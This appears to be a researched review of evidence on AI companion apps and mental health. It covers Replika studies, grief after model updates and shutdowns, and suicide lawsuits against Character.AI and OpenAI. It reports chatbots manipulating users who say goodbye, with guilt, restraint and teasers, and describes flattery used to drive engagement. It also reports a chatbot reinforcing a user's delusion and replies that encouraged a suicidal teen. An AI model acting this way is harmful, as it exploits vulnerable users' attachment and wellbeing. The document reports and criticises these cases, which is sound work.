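Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2024), in *Too Human and Not Human Enough*, analysed 582 posts about mental health that Replika users wrote on Reddit between 2017 and 2021. Many users praised the app, but others described harm that came from depending on it emotionally. They felt that Replika had needs and emotions they had to look after, which made this dependence different from a compulsion to check a phone. Some felt guilty about not giving it enough attention. These posts are some of the earliest evidence that companion apps can trigger a user's urge to give care.

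De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, dismiss this and similar studies as anecdotal, since people who already have mental health problems may be more likely to use such apps. That is a fair objection to any claim that Replika caused the problems, but it matters less for the finding about guilt, because users could hardly have felt guilty towards a chatbot before they had one. However, the posts can't show how common the guilt was, and they concern much less capable chatbots than today's.

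### Two years of posts from the same people

Yuan and colleagues, a team from Aalto University in Finland and partners in the United States and Singapore, tried to get closer to cause and effect by following the same Reddit users over time:

1. They searched for people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep", and treated each person's first post in any Replika forum as the starting date. They then collected everything that person had posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after.
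2. They did the same for people who posted about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted about films or cute animals but not about AI. The last group received made-up starting dates.
3. They estimated how likely each person was to be a Replika poster, based on posting habits, vocabulary and signs of distress, and compared people with similar estimates. This is called propensity score matching.
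4. They checked whether the language of the 1,984 matched Replika posters had changed differently from that of the comparison groups, each of which had more than 5,600 people.

The table gives the differences after matching. Those marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

| Language in posts | Compared with chatbot posters | Compared with voice assistant posters | Compared with people who didn't post about AI |
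|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +91% | +106% | +63% |
| Suicidal thoughts | +52% | +28% | +38% |
| Depression | +6% | −5% (n.s.) | +15% |
| Anxiety | +2% (n.s.) | −20% | +10% (n.s.) |
| Interpersonal focus | +10% | +13% | +13% |

The paper's average changes in loneliness, which appear to be proportions, are a rise of 3% among Replika posters and falls of 30% to 47% in the comparison groups. Nearly all of the difference therefore comes from other people sounding less lonely. The figures for loneliness look alarming, but they don't mean that Replika posters wrote about it twice as often as before. Replika might have stopped its users from improving as the comparison groups did, or the groups might have differed in ways the matching missed.

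The result for suicidal language is more worrying, because such language rose by 12% among the Replika posters themselves. A second analysis, which compared the groups' changes day by day, also found more loneliness and suicidal language among Replika posters. For loneliness, the difference was about half a percentage point, or one extra post in every 200.

The greater interpersonal focus means that people wrote more about relationships. This could be a sign of connection, though in a Replika forum those relationships may well be with Replika.

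### How software infers distress from text

Yuan and colleagues used software rather than human readers to classify these millions of posts. To detect loneliness, they trained a program to recognize words and short phrases typical of posts on a forum for lonely people. They then calculated the share of each person's posts that the program flagged. They did the same for depression, anxiety, stress and suicide, using programs trained on forums about those topics. All the programs were about 90% accurate on test posts.

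When distress is rare, a program that classifies 90% of posts correctly can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 posts express loneliness, and that the program is right about 90% of posts of each kind. It will correctly flag 18 of the lonely posts and wrongly flag 98 of the others.

Such errors matter little if they are equally common before and after the starting date, but here they may not be. Someone who starts writing about a companion will probably use words like "friend" and "alone" more often, whatever their mood. The problem would be worse if the scores included posts in the Replika forums, because by definition nobody had posted there in the first year.

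Another difficulty is that the analysis treats a person's first post about a companion as the start of use. If someone had used Replika happily for a year and first posted about it in February 2023, when the company suddenly changed the app, the analysis would attribute their anger and sadness to starting to use a companion. This may have happened often, because the search for Replika posters covered posts from January 2023 onwards.

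Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes Yuan and colleagues' work as one of the first causal, long-term studies of its kind. But in their paper, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish true causality or rule out the influence of events in people's lives.

### What the interviews added

The team also interviewed 18 American adults who used Replika, Character.AI or similar apps. Some said the chatbot helped them deal with other people. One man whose conversations with a friend kept trailing off practised with a fictional character who resembled her, and said it helped him organise his thoughts.

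Other participants had withdrawn from people. A young woman said Replika was enough for her and she didn't see the need for friends. She had tried to put human connection first, but kept ending up alone in bed, chatting to Replika. Another participant had nobody to talk to, and his chatbot advised him to look for more people.

Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, explains the Reddit results by saying that constant support from a chatbot makes human relationships seem more demanding, so that "over time, people stop reaching out". The young woman's account fits this well. But disapproval from other people could also leave users isolated and lonely, even if the chatbot did not. One woman told the interviewers that most people she had told about her chatbots reacted negatively, and a man's family complained about how much he used chatbots. The team interviewed each person only once, so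 it can't tell which came first.

### When Replika changed overnight

A sudden change to an app is a better test of cause and effect, because users don't choose when it happens. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because of risks to children. The company responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere, without warning. Chatbots that had flirted with their users began replying, "let's change the subject". Users wrote of heartbreak and sexual rejection, and forum moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In late March, the company let people who had joined before February go back to the old version.

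De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues first examined 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. The daily average rose from 24 positive and 23 negative posts before the app change to 60 positive and 141 negative posts afterwards. Because positive posts also more than doubled, the uproar evidently drew more people into the forums, and some of the increase in negative posts may have come from people who had not posted before.

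The researchers found no rise in the share of negative posts at the same time of year in 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023. This rules out some other explanations, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the removal caused the reaction on the forums.

Their final paper, *Mourning the Loss of AI Companions* (2026), also covers the ChatGPT update of August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the standard model and withdrew GPT-4o, which many users had found warmer. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, gives the main results from 54,861 posts written in the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forum. Users of both described their chatbot as "gone" or as having become "someone else".

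The size of the Replika effect depends on the analysis. The daily averages in the earlier paper imply that about 25% of posts were already negative before the change, which would make the rise about half as large. The two papers may have used different software, forums or dates. Both found a rise in negative posts, but its exact size is uncertain.

About 20% of Replika posts and 15% of ChatGPT posts about losing an attachment also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". These percentages describe a selected group of posts, not users, and De Freitas stresses that they are not clinical assessments.

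### Loss, disappointment or anger at a company

People also complain loudly when a company spoils a product they have paid for, so negative posts alone don't prove grief. Better evidence comes from the survey in which Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology. The 120 respondents expected to be about as disappointed by losing Replika (74.9 out of 100) as by losing their favourite app (75.4), so their answers about mourning don't seem to reflect just ordinary disappointment. They came from Replika's official online communities, where its chief executive had helped post the survey, so they were probably unusually devoted.

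Anger at OpenAI was clearly part of the reaction to GPT-5. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* describes an analysis of 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign, which demanded GPT-4o back. About 27% of the posts showed emotional attachment, such as by calling GPT-4o a friend. The researcher concluded that the collective protest was driven more by OpenAI forcing the switch on people than by attachment alone. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users, then retired it permanently on 13 February 2026. The Guardian reported that many users mourned again, although this time they had two weeks' notice.

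Smaller changes can upset people too. *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Using Large Language Model-based Conversational Agents* (2023) describes what Replika users call "post-update blues", when a companion loses memories or seems to have a new personality after a routine update. This could last from hours to months, and some users brought back the old personality by rating the companion's replies. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) proposes that users can fit a few oddities into their idea of a companion, and experience a loss only when too many defining features change at once. Nobody seems to have tested how many changes that takes.

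### Shutdowns

When the app Soulmate closed in 2023, a user called Mike lost his companion, Anne. He told Jaime Banks, a researcher at Syracuse University, "I hope she can come back," according to Scientific American. Banks collected written accounts from 58 users around the time of the closure. According to the university, a few were only disappointed and others were deeply distraught. Many described the closure as a literal or metaphorical death and tried to recreate their companion on another platform.

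Children can lose companions in the same way. Moxie, a talking robot for children, relied on servers run by its maker, Embodied, which announced in late 2024 that it was closing. Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, summarise a case study by Cagiltay and colleagues, who found that the abrupt ending placed heavy emotional and technical burdens on families. Cagiltay and colleagues want companies to plan for such endings by explaining them, helping owners say goodbye and preserving what they can.

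Warning people that an ending is coming probably helps. Do and colleagues also cite an experiment in which users felt less loss when they knew in advance that an immersive conversation with an AI would end. The most attached users benefited most.

Do and colleagues looked for a general pattern in 30 shutdowns and major changes on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Language expressing anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and intense grief rose on the relevant forums as soon as the changes began. The rise tended to be larger when the change cut off more of the ways users related to their companion, and when the company did less to help users through the change.

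This result partly follows from how the team chose the events. Except for complete losses of access, the team included an event only if there was already a record of users reacting badly to it. The study therefore can't show that changes to companions usually cause distress. The comparisons among the 30 events are more useful because they give companies some idea of which changes to handle most carefully.

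### Why grief doesn't show that the companion was harmful

Distress after a loss is good evidence that a bond mattered, but it is less certain that the bond was an attachment in the strict psychological sense. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies, which found that people form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots but that the evidence does not show true attachment or a behavioural addiction.

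Even a very strong bond isn't necessarily harmful. People also grieve for pets and friends who were good for them. Someone whose companion had been helping them through depression would probably feel worse when it vanished, but so would someone who had given up their friends for it, and their posts in the following week might look the same.

De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI is "not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient. He thinks the danger is that it leaves users vulnerable to the company's later decisions. That vulnerability is a drawback even for people who benefit from a companion while it lasts. De Freitas also notes that users who described their chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely than others to mention poor mental health after the updates.

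To find out whether the relationship itself had done harm, researchers would need to know how users were doing before they had a companion, while they had it and long after they lost it. If users eventually saw more of their friends and felt better than they had with the companion, the relationship had probably been holding them back. The studies of forum posts mostly cover the first few weeks after the loss, when almost anyone would be upset at losing something they valued.

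### What apps say when users leave

Researchers can also study companion apps directly by creating an account and seeing what happens. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. Some later summaries mention only five, apparently because they leave out Flourish, a wellbeing app that the researchers included as a contrast.

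The audit covered 200 farewells per app, or 1,200 in total. None came from actual users, although the paper calls them "real farewells". OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote four friendly messages to each chatbot, and the researchers then sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers classified the chatbot's reply.

They judged the reply manipulative in 59% of cases on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The average for these five apps was 37.4%. Flourish never gave a manipulative reply, so the average for all six was 31%. De Freitas has a financial stake in Flourish, which is a good reason for other researchers to repeat the comparison.

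The researchers then tested five of the six tactics in an experiment. They asked 1,161 adults to talk to their chatbot, Jessie, for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received either a neutral or a manipulative reply, and could leave at once or carry on for up to ten more minutes. The table shows results from both the audit and the experiment. The percentages add up to more than 100, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.

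| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting it is too soon to go | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 | 1.0 |
| Implying that leaving hurts the chatbot | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 42 | 0.9 |
| Pressing for an answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 | 1.5 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 98 | 3.6 |
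| Restraining the user | "No, you're not going." | 13% | 63 | 1.6 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | carrying on with the conversation | 3% | – | – |
| Neutral reply, for comparison | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 16 | 0.2 |

All five tactics kept people talking for longer than the neutral reply did. The paper's headline figure is an increase of "up to 14×", but this must refer to the number of messages, which was close to zero after the neutral reply. The most effective tactic kept people talking for about six times as long, or an extra 82 seconds, and the others added between 26 and 47 seconds.

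Hints that the chatbot had more to say kept people in the conversation by making them curious. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed, and anger led them to send more messages but not to stay longer. Of 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. After the chatbot pretended to grab one person by the arm, that person offered to return "after 8:00 pm EST".

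Guilt did not explain why people stayed. This is only weak evidence against the theory that companions exploit the urge to give care, since the participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. A second experiment with 1,160 people found that hinting at something more worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. Neither experiment can show how devoted users respond to months of such replies.

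### How much manipulation is there?

The audit's figures depend on what counts as manipulation. The most common tactic, suggesting that the user is leaving too soon, includes remarks a friend might make at the end of an evening. A stricter definition would give a lower figure, but replies that tried to restrain the user would surely still count.

It is also unclear whether anyone designed the replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to a random selection of popular characters, and a language model playing a possessive boyfriend may cling to the user because that suits the part. De Freitas and colleagues point out that these companies earn more when people stay longer, which gives them a reason to encourage such replies or leave them alone. An outside audit can't tell which of these a company did, though the effect on the user is the same either way.

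The tactics also depend on the user saying goodbye, and most conversations end without a farewell. The researchers found one in 23% of real conversations with Cleverbot and 12% of those with Flourish. Farewells were much more common in long conversations, so the most engaged users are probably the most exposed to manipulative replies.

A final experiment tested whether these tactics might drive customers away. Each of 1,137 people read one of the replies and imagined that it came from an app they used. On a 100-point scale, their intention to stop using the app averaged 74 after the attempt at restraint, 46 after a neutral reply and 43 after the hint at something more to say, although people recognised the hint as more manipulative than a neutral reply. The tactic that kept people longest therefore did not increase their intention to stop using the app, so companies have little commercial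 reason to give it up.

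## Case reports of serious harm and the legal response

A few people have died by suicide or become delusional after long, intimate conversations with chatbots. Court filings and a clinical report reproduce some of these conversations, including replies that look dangerous in hindsight. Case reports like these can't show how common such harm is or what caused it. New York and California now require companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but nobody seems to have measured whether these rules prevent harm.

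### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after using Character.AI for about ten months. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida on whether the case could go ahead, gives a detailed account. It relies on the plaintiff's allegations, which a judge has to treat as true at that stage, so it is not a finding of fact.

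The ruling quotes some of Setzer's messages. He mostly talked to characters imitating people from *Game of Thrones*, and some exchanges were romantic and sexual. One character asked him to stay faithful to it and ignore other women's interest in him. He wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without this character, and that when they were apart they both "get really depressed and go crazy". He was apparently distressed by separation and believed the chatbot was too, which fits the theories of attachment and caregiving.

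Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a Senate subcommittee that Setzer had confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot and that it never advised him to talk to a human. In his last exchange, Setzer told the character that he would come home to it, and it urged him to do so. Its last replies did not mention death. A language model continuing a love story could have produced them without any intention, but that would still be a serious safety failure.

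The cause of his decline is less certain. Garcia alleges that within a couple of months he was addicted to the app, spent more time alone in his bedroom and left his basketball team. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and suspected social media. The app may have made him ill, he may have relied on it more because he was already struggling, or both.

Character.AI said it cared deeply about its users' safety, according to an Associated Press report republished by the Free Speech Center. In court, it argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech and that the app was not a product under product liability law. The judge was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage". She also rejected Google's request to find that it could not be liable for aiding the alleged misconduct (Brittain, 2025, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face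 Mother’s Lawsuit*).

No court decided whether the app contributed to Setzer's death. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with several families, on undisclosed terms and without admitting liability in the filings. Much of the evidence may never become public. Garcia testified that Character.AI had called her son's final messages trade secrets, so she had not been allowed to read them, although her lawyers had.

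Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the platform with a bid worth more than $32 million, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December (Faisal, 2026, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*).

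The sale also raises the question of who should control what people confided to their companions. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that 42 state attorneys general tried to block the sale. The attorneys general say the company holds chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors.

### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

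Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. According to the lawsuit his parents filed that August, he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it about his mental health. Some researchers have proposed that such a shift from practical tasks to emotional support can lead to dependence.

The family of a teenager who died by suicide sued OpenAI for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, alleging that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach". They also say that OpenAI could have cut off conversations about self-harm, since it already blocked requests for copyrighted material (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

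OpenAI denies that its product was responsible. In its court response, it said that Raine had had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides can find support in the chat records. Other replies could still have been harmful despite the referrals to help, but that alone wouldn't prove that they caused his death.

The Raines' case is unresolved. In early 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including theirs, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In August, another judge approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Campaigners filed four more suits in October and expect them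 to join the same proceedings.

### A delusion about a dead brother

Joseph Pierre and other psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, published a clinical report in 2025 about a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through ChatGPT. She had no history of psychosis or mania. After a day and a half without sleep, she stayed up another night asking the chatbot to help her find a digital version of him.

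Her doctors could read the conversation, in which ChatGPT told her that it could not replace her brother but also listed traces he had left online and assured her that she wasn't crazy. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication. Three months later, after another period of poor sleep and chatbot use, the delusions returned and she went back to hospital.

She had in effect tried to turn a general assistant into a griefbot. The chat record is good evidence that the chatbot reinforced her belief, but not that it caused her psychosis. She was taking a prescribed stimulant, and both stimulants and lack of sleep can contribute to psychosis. The report involved no legal claim against OpenAI.

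### Why neither deaths nor rescues give a rate

Some users believe that a companion saved their life. Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 (3%) volunteered that the app had stopped them from attempting suicide. De Freitas cites this result as a sign that companions may help with mental health.

Some of the 30 may well be right, but most people who think about suicide don't attempt it, so nobody can tell what these students would have done without Replika. The survey also covered only people who had used the app for more than a month, and anyone who had died could not answer. But it may have missed students who had benefited and didn't mention it. The 3% is therefore the share of respondents who reported being helped, not an estimate of how many suicides Replika prevents.

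Lawsuits have the opposite bias, because families sue after a death, which leaves out the conversations that went well. If 20 million people used a chatbot that had no effect on suicide, about 2,000 of them would still die by suicide each year, at a rate of 10 per 100,000 that is typical of many countries. Some would have confided in the chatbot, and some of its replies would look terrible afterwards. The total would also be 2,000 if the chatbot caused 100 deaths and prevented 100 others.

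OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is more than a million people a week. The estimate shows the scale of the need for safe replies, but not whether talking to ChatGPT helped or harmed these people.

A randomised trial could hardly settle the question. At the same rate of 10 per 100,000, a one-year trial would need nearly half a million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% fall in suicides. Even the Purrble trial, which recruited young people at high risk, found no clear effect on self-harm. Researchers could more realistically compare the chat records of people who had attempted suicide with those of similar people who had not. Companies would have to cooperate, and users or their families would have to agree.

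### Testing chatbots and toys with simulated users

Testers can check how a chatbot responds to danger without waiting for a real user to get hurt. De Freitas cites audits in which companion apps often responded inappropriately to users who described depression, anxiety or thoughts of self-harm.

Ryan McBain and colleagues at the research organisation RAND tested three general assistants, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, by asking each one 30 questions about suicide 100 times, which produced 9,000 answers. Clinicians had already rated how risky each question would be to answer. ChatGPT and Claude never gave direct answers to the riskiest questions. But the chatbots did not reliably distinguish between levels of risk among the questions in the middle of the range, which someone in distress may well ask.

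Two campaigning groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, tested Character.AI with accounts registered to children. In 50 hours of conversation, the adult testers counted 669 harmful interactions, or about one every four and a half minutes. These included sexual approaches and encouragement to deceive parents. The figure depends on which characters the testers chose and what they counted as harmful, so it doesn't estimate what an average teenager would have seen. The test took place before the company decided in October 2025 to stop under-18s from having open-ended chats.

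AI toys have had similar failures. In late 2025, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, examined four toys that talk to children, too few to estimate a failure rate. One of them, a teddy bear called Kumma that ran on an OpenAI model, told testers where to find dangerous household objects and discussed sexual topics in detail. OpenAI suspended the manufacturer's access, and the manufacturer withdrew the bear but soon put it back on sale.

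Kumma's safeguards weakened as conversations went on. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could also become less reliable in long exchanges. Tests that send one question at a time, as RAND's did, may therefore make chatbots look safer than they are for the people who confide in them most.

### What New York and California require

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's, known as SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Both laws define a companion by its ability to sustain a relationship with the user, so they could cover some general assistants as well as apps sold as companions. The table lists the main duties in each law as enacted.

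| Duty | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | tell users at the start that they are not talking to a human, at least once a day | tell users it is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and always tell known minors |
| Crisis protocol | make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services | prevent content about suicide or self-harm, refer users who express such thoughts, and publish the protocol |
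| Reminders and breaks | repeat the disclosure every three hours of continued use | every three hours, remind known minors to take a break and that the chatbot is not human |
| Protection of minors | no separate duty | take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions |

Garcia alleges that many Character.AI characters insisted they were real people when users asked. Disclosing that they are artificial would correct such claims, but it is less likely to prevent attachment, since many people find comfort in companions and griefbots they know are artificial. A reminder could also hurt, as one griefbot user feared.

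The crisis protocol has the strongest rationale, because tests have repeatedly found unsafe replies. But a referral is only useful if the person follows it up, and OpenAI's account of the Raine case describes many referrals that did not prevent a death. From July 2027, California will require companies to report how many referrals they made. The count won't show how many people contacted a crisis service or whether they were safer as a result.

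Most users will rarely see the three-hour reminder. In the four-week ChatGPT study, even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. Character.AI users may spend far longer. Garcia cites public reports of an average above two hours a day, though that time could be spread over many short sessions. The evidence linking heavy use to loneliness is mostly correlational, and researchers do not seem to have tested whether a reminder at three hours has any effect. Neither law, as enacted, specifically bans the manipulative replies that some apps give when users say goodbye.

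Protecting minors from sexual content can be justified with little evidence of long-term psychological effects. In practice, California's extra duties are limited because they apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor. Character.AI went further by barring minors from open-ended chats and checking ages, but lawyers for the families worried about cutting off dependent teenagers so suddenly. That concern is reasonable given how adults reacted when Replika changed. Nobody seems to have published a study of how the teenagers fared.

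### Federal questions and state lawsuits

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm to children, make money from engagement and enforce age limits. The order is part of an inquiry that gathers information and doesn't itself impose duties on companies. The inquiry's value for research depends on how much of the companies' responses the commission publishes.

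States have also sued under older laws. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026, four months after a similar one from Florida. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. They also argue that it used flattery and imitations of human emotion to keep people engaged and make them dependent.

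The trials of friendlier and more flattering chatbots give this last argument some support, but the effects were small, appeared in adults over a few weeks, and did not include suicide or psychosis. To show that a company knew about more serious harm, the states would need its internal records, which outside researchers have rarely been able to see.
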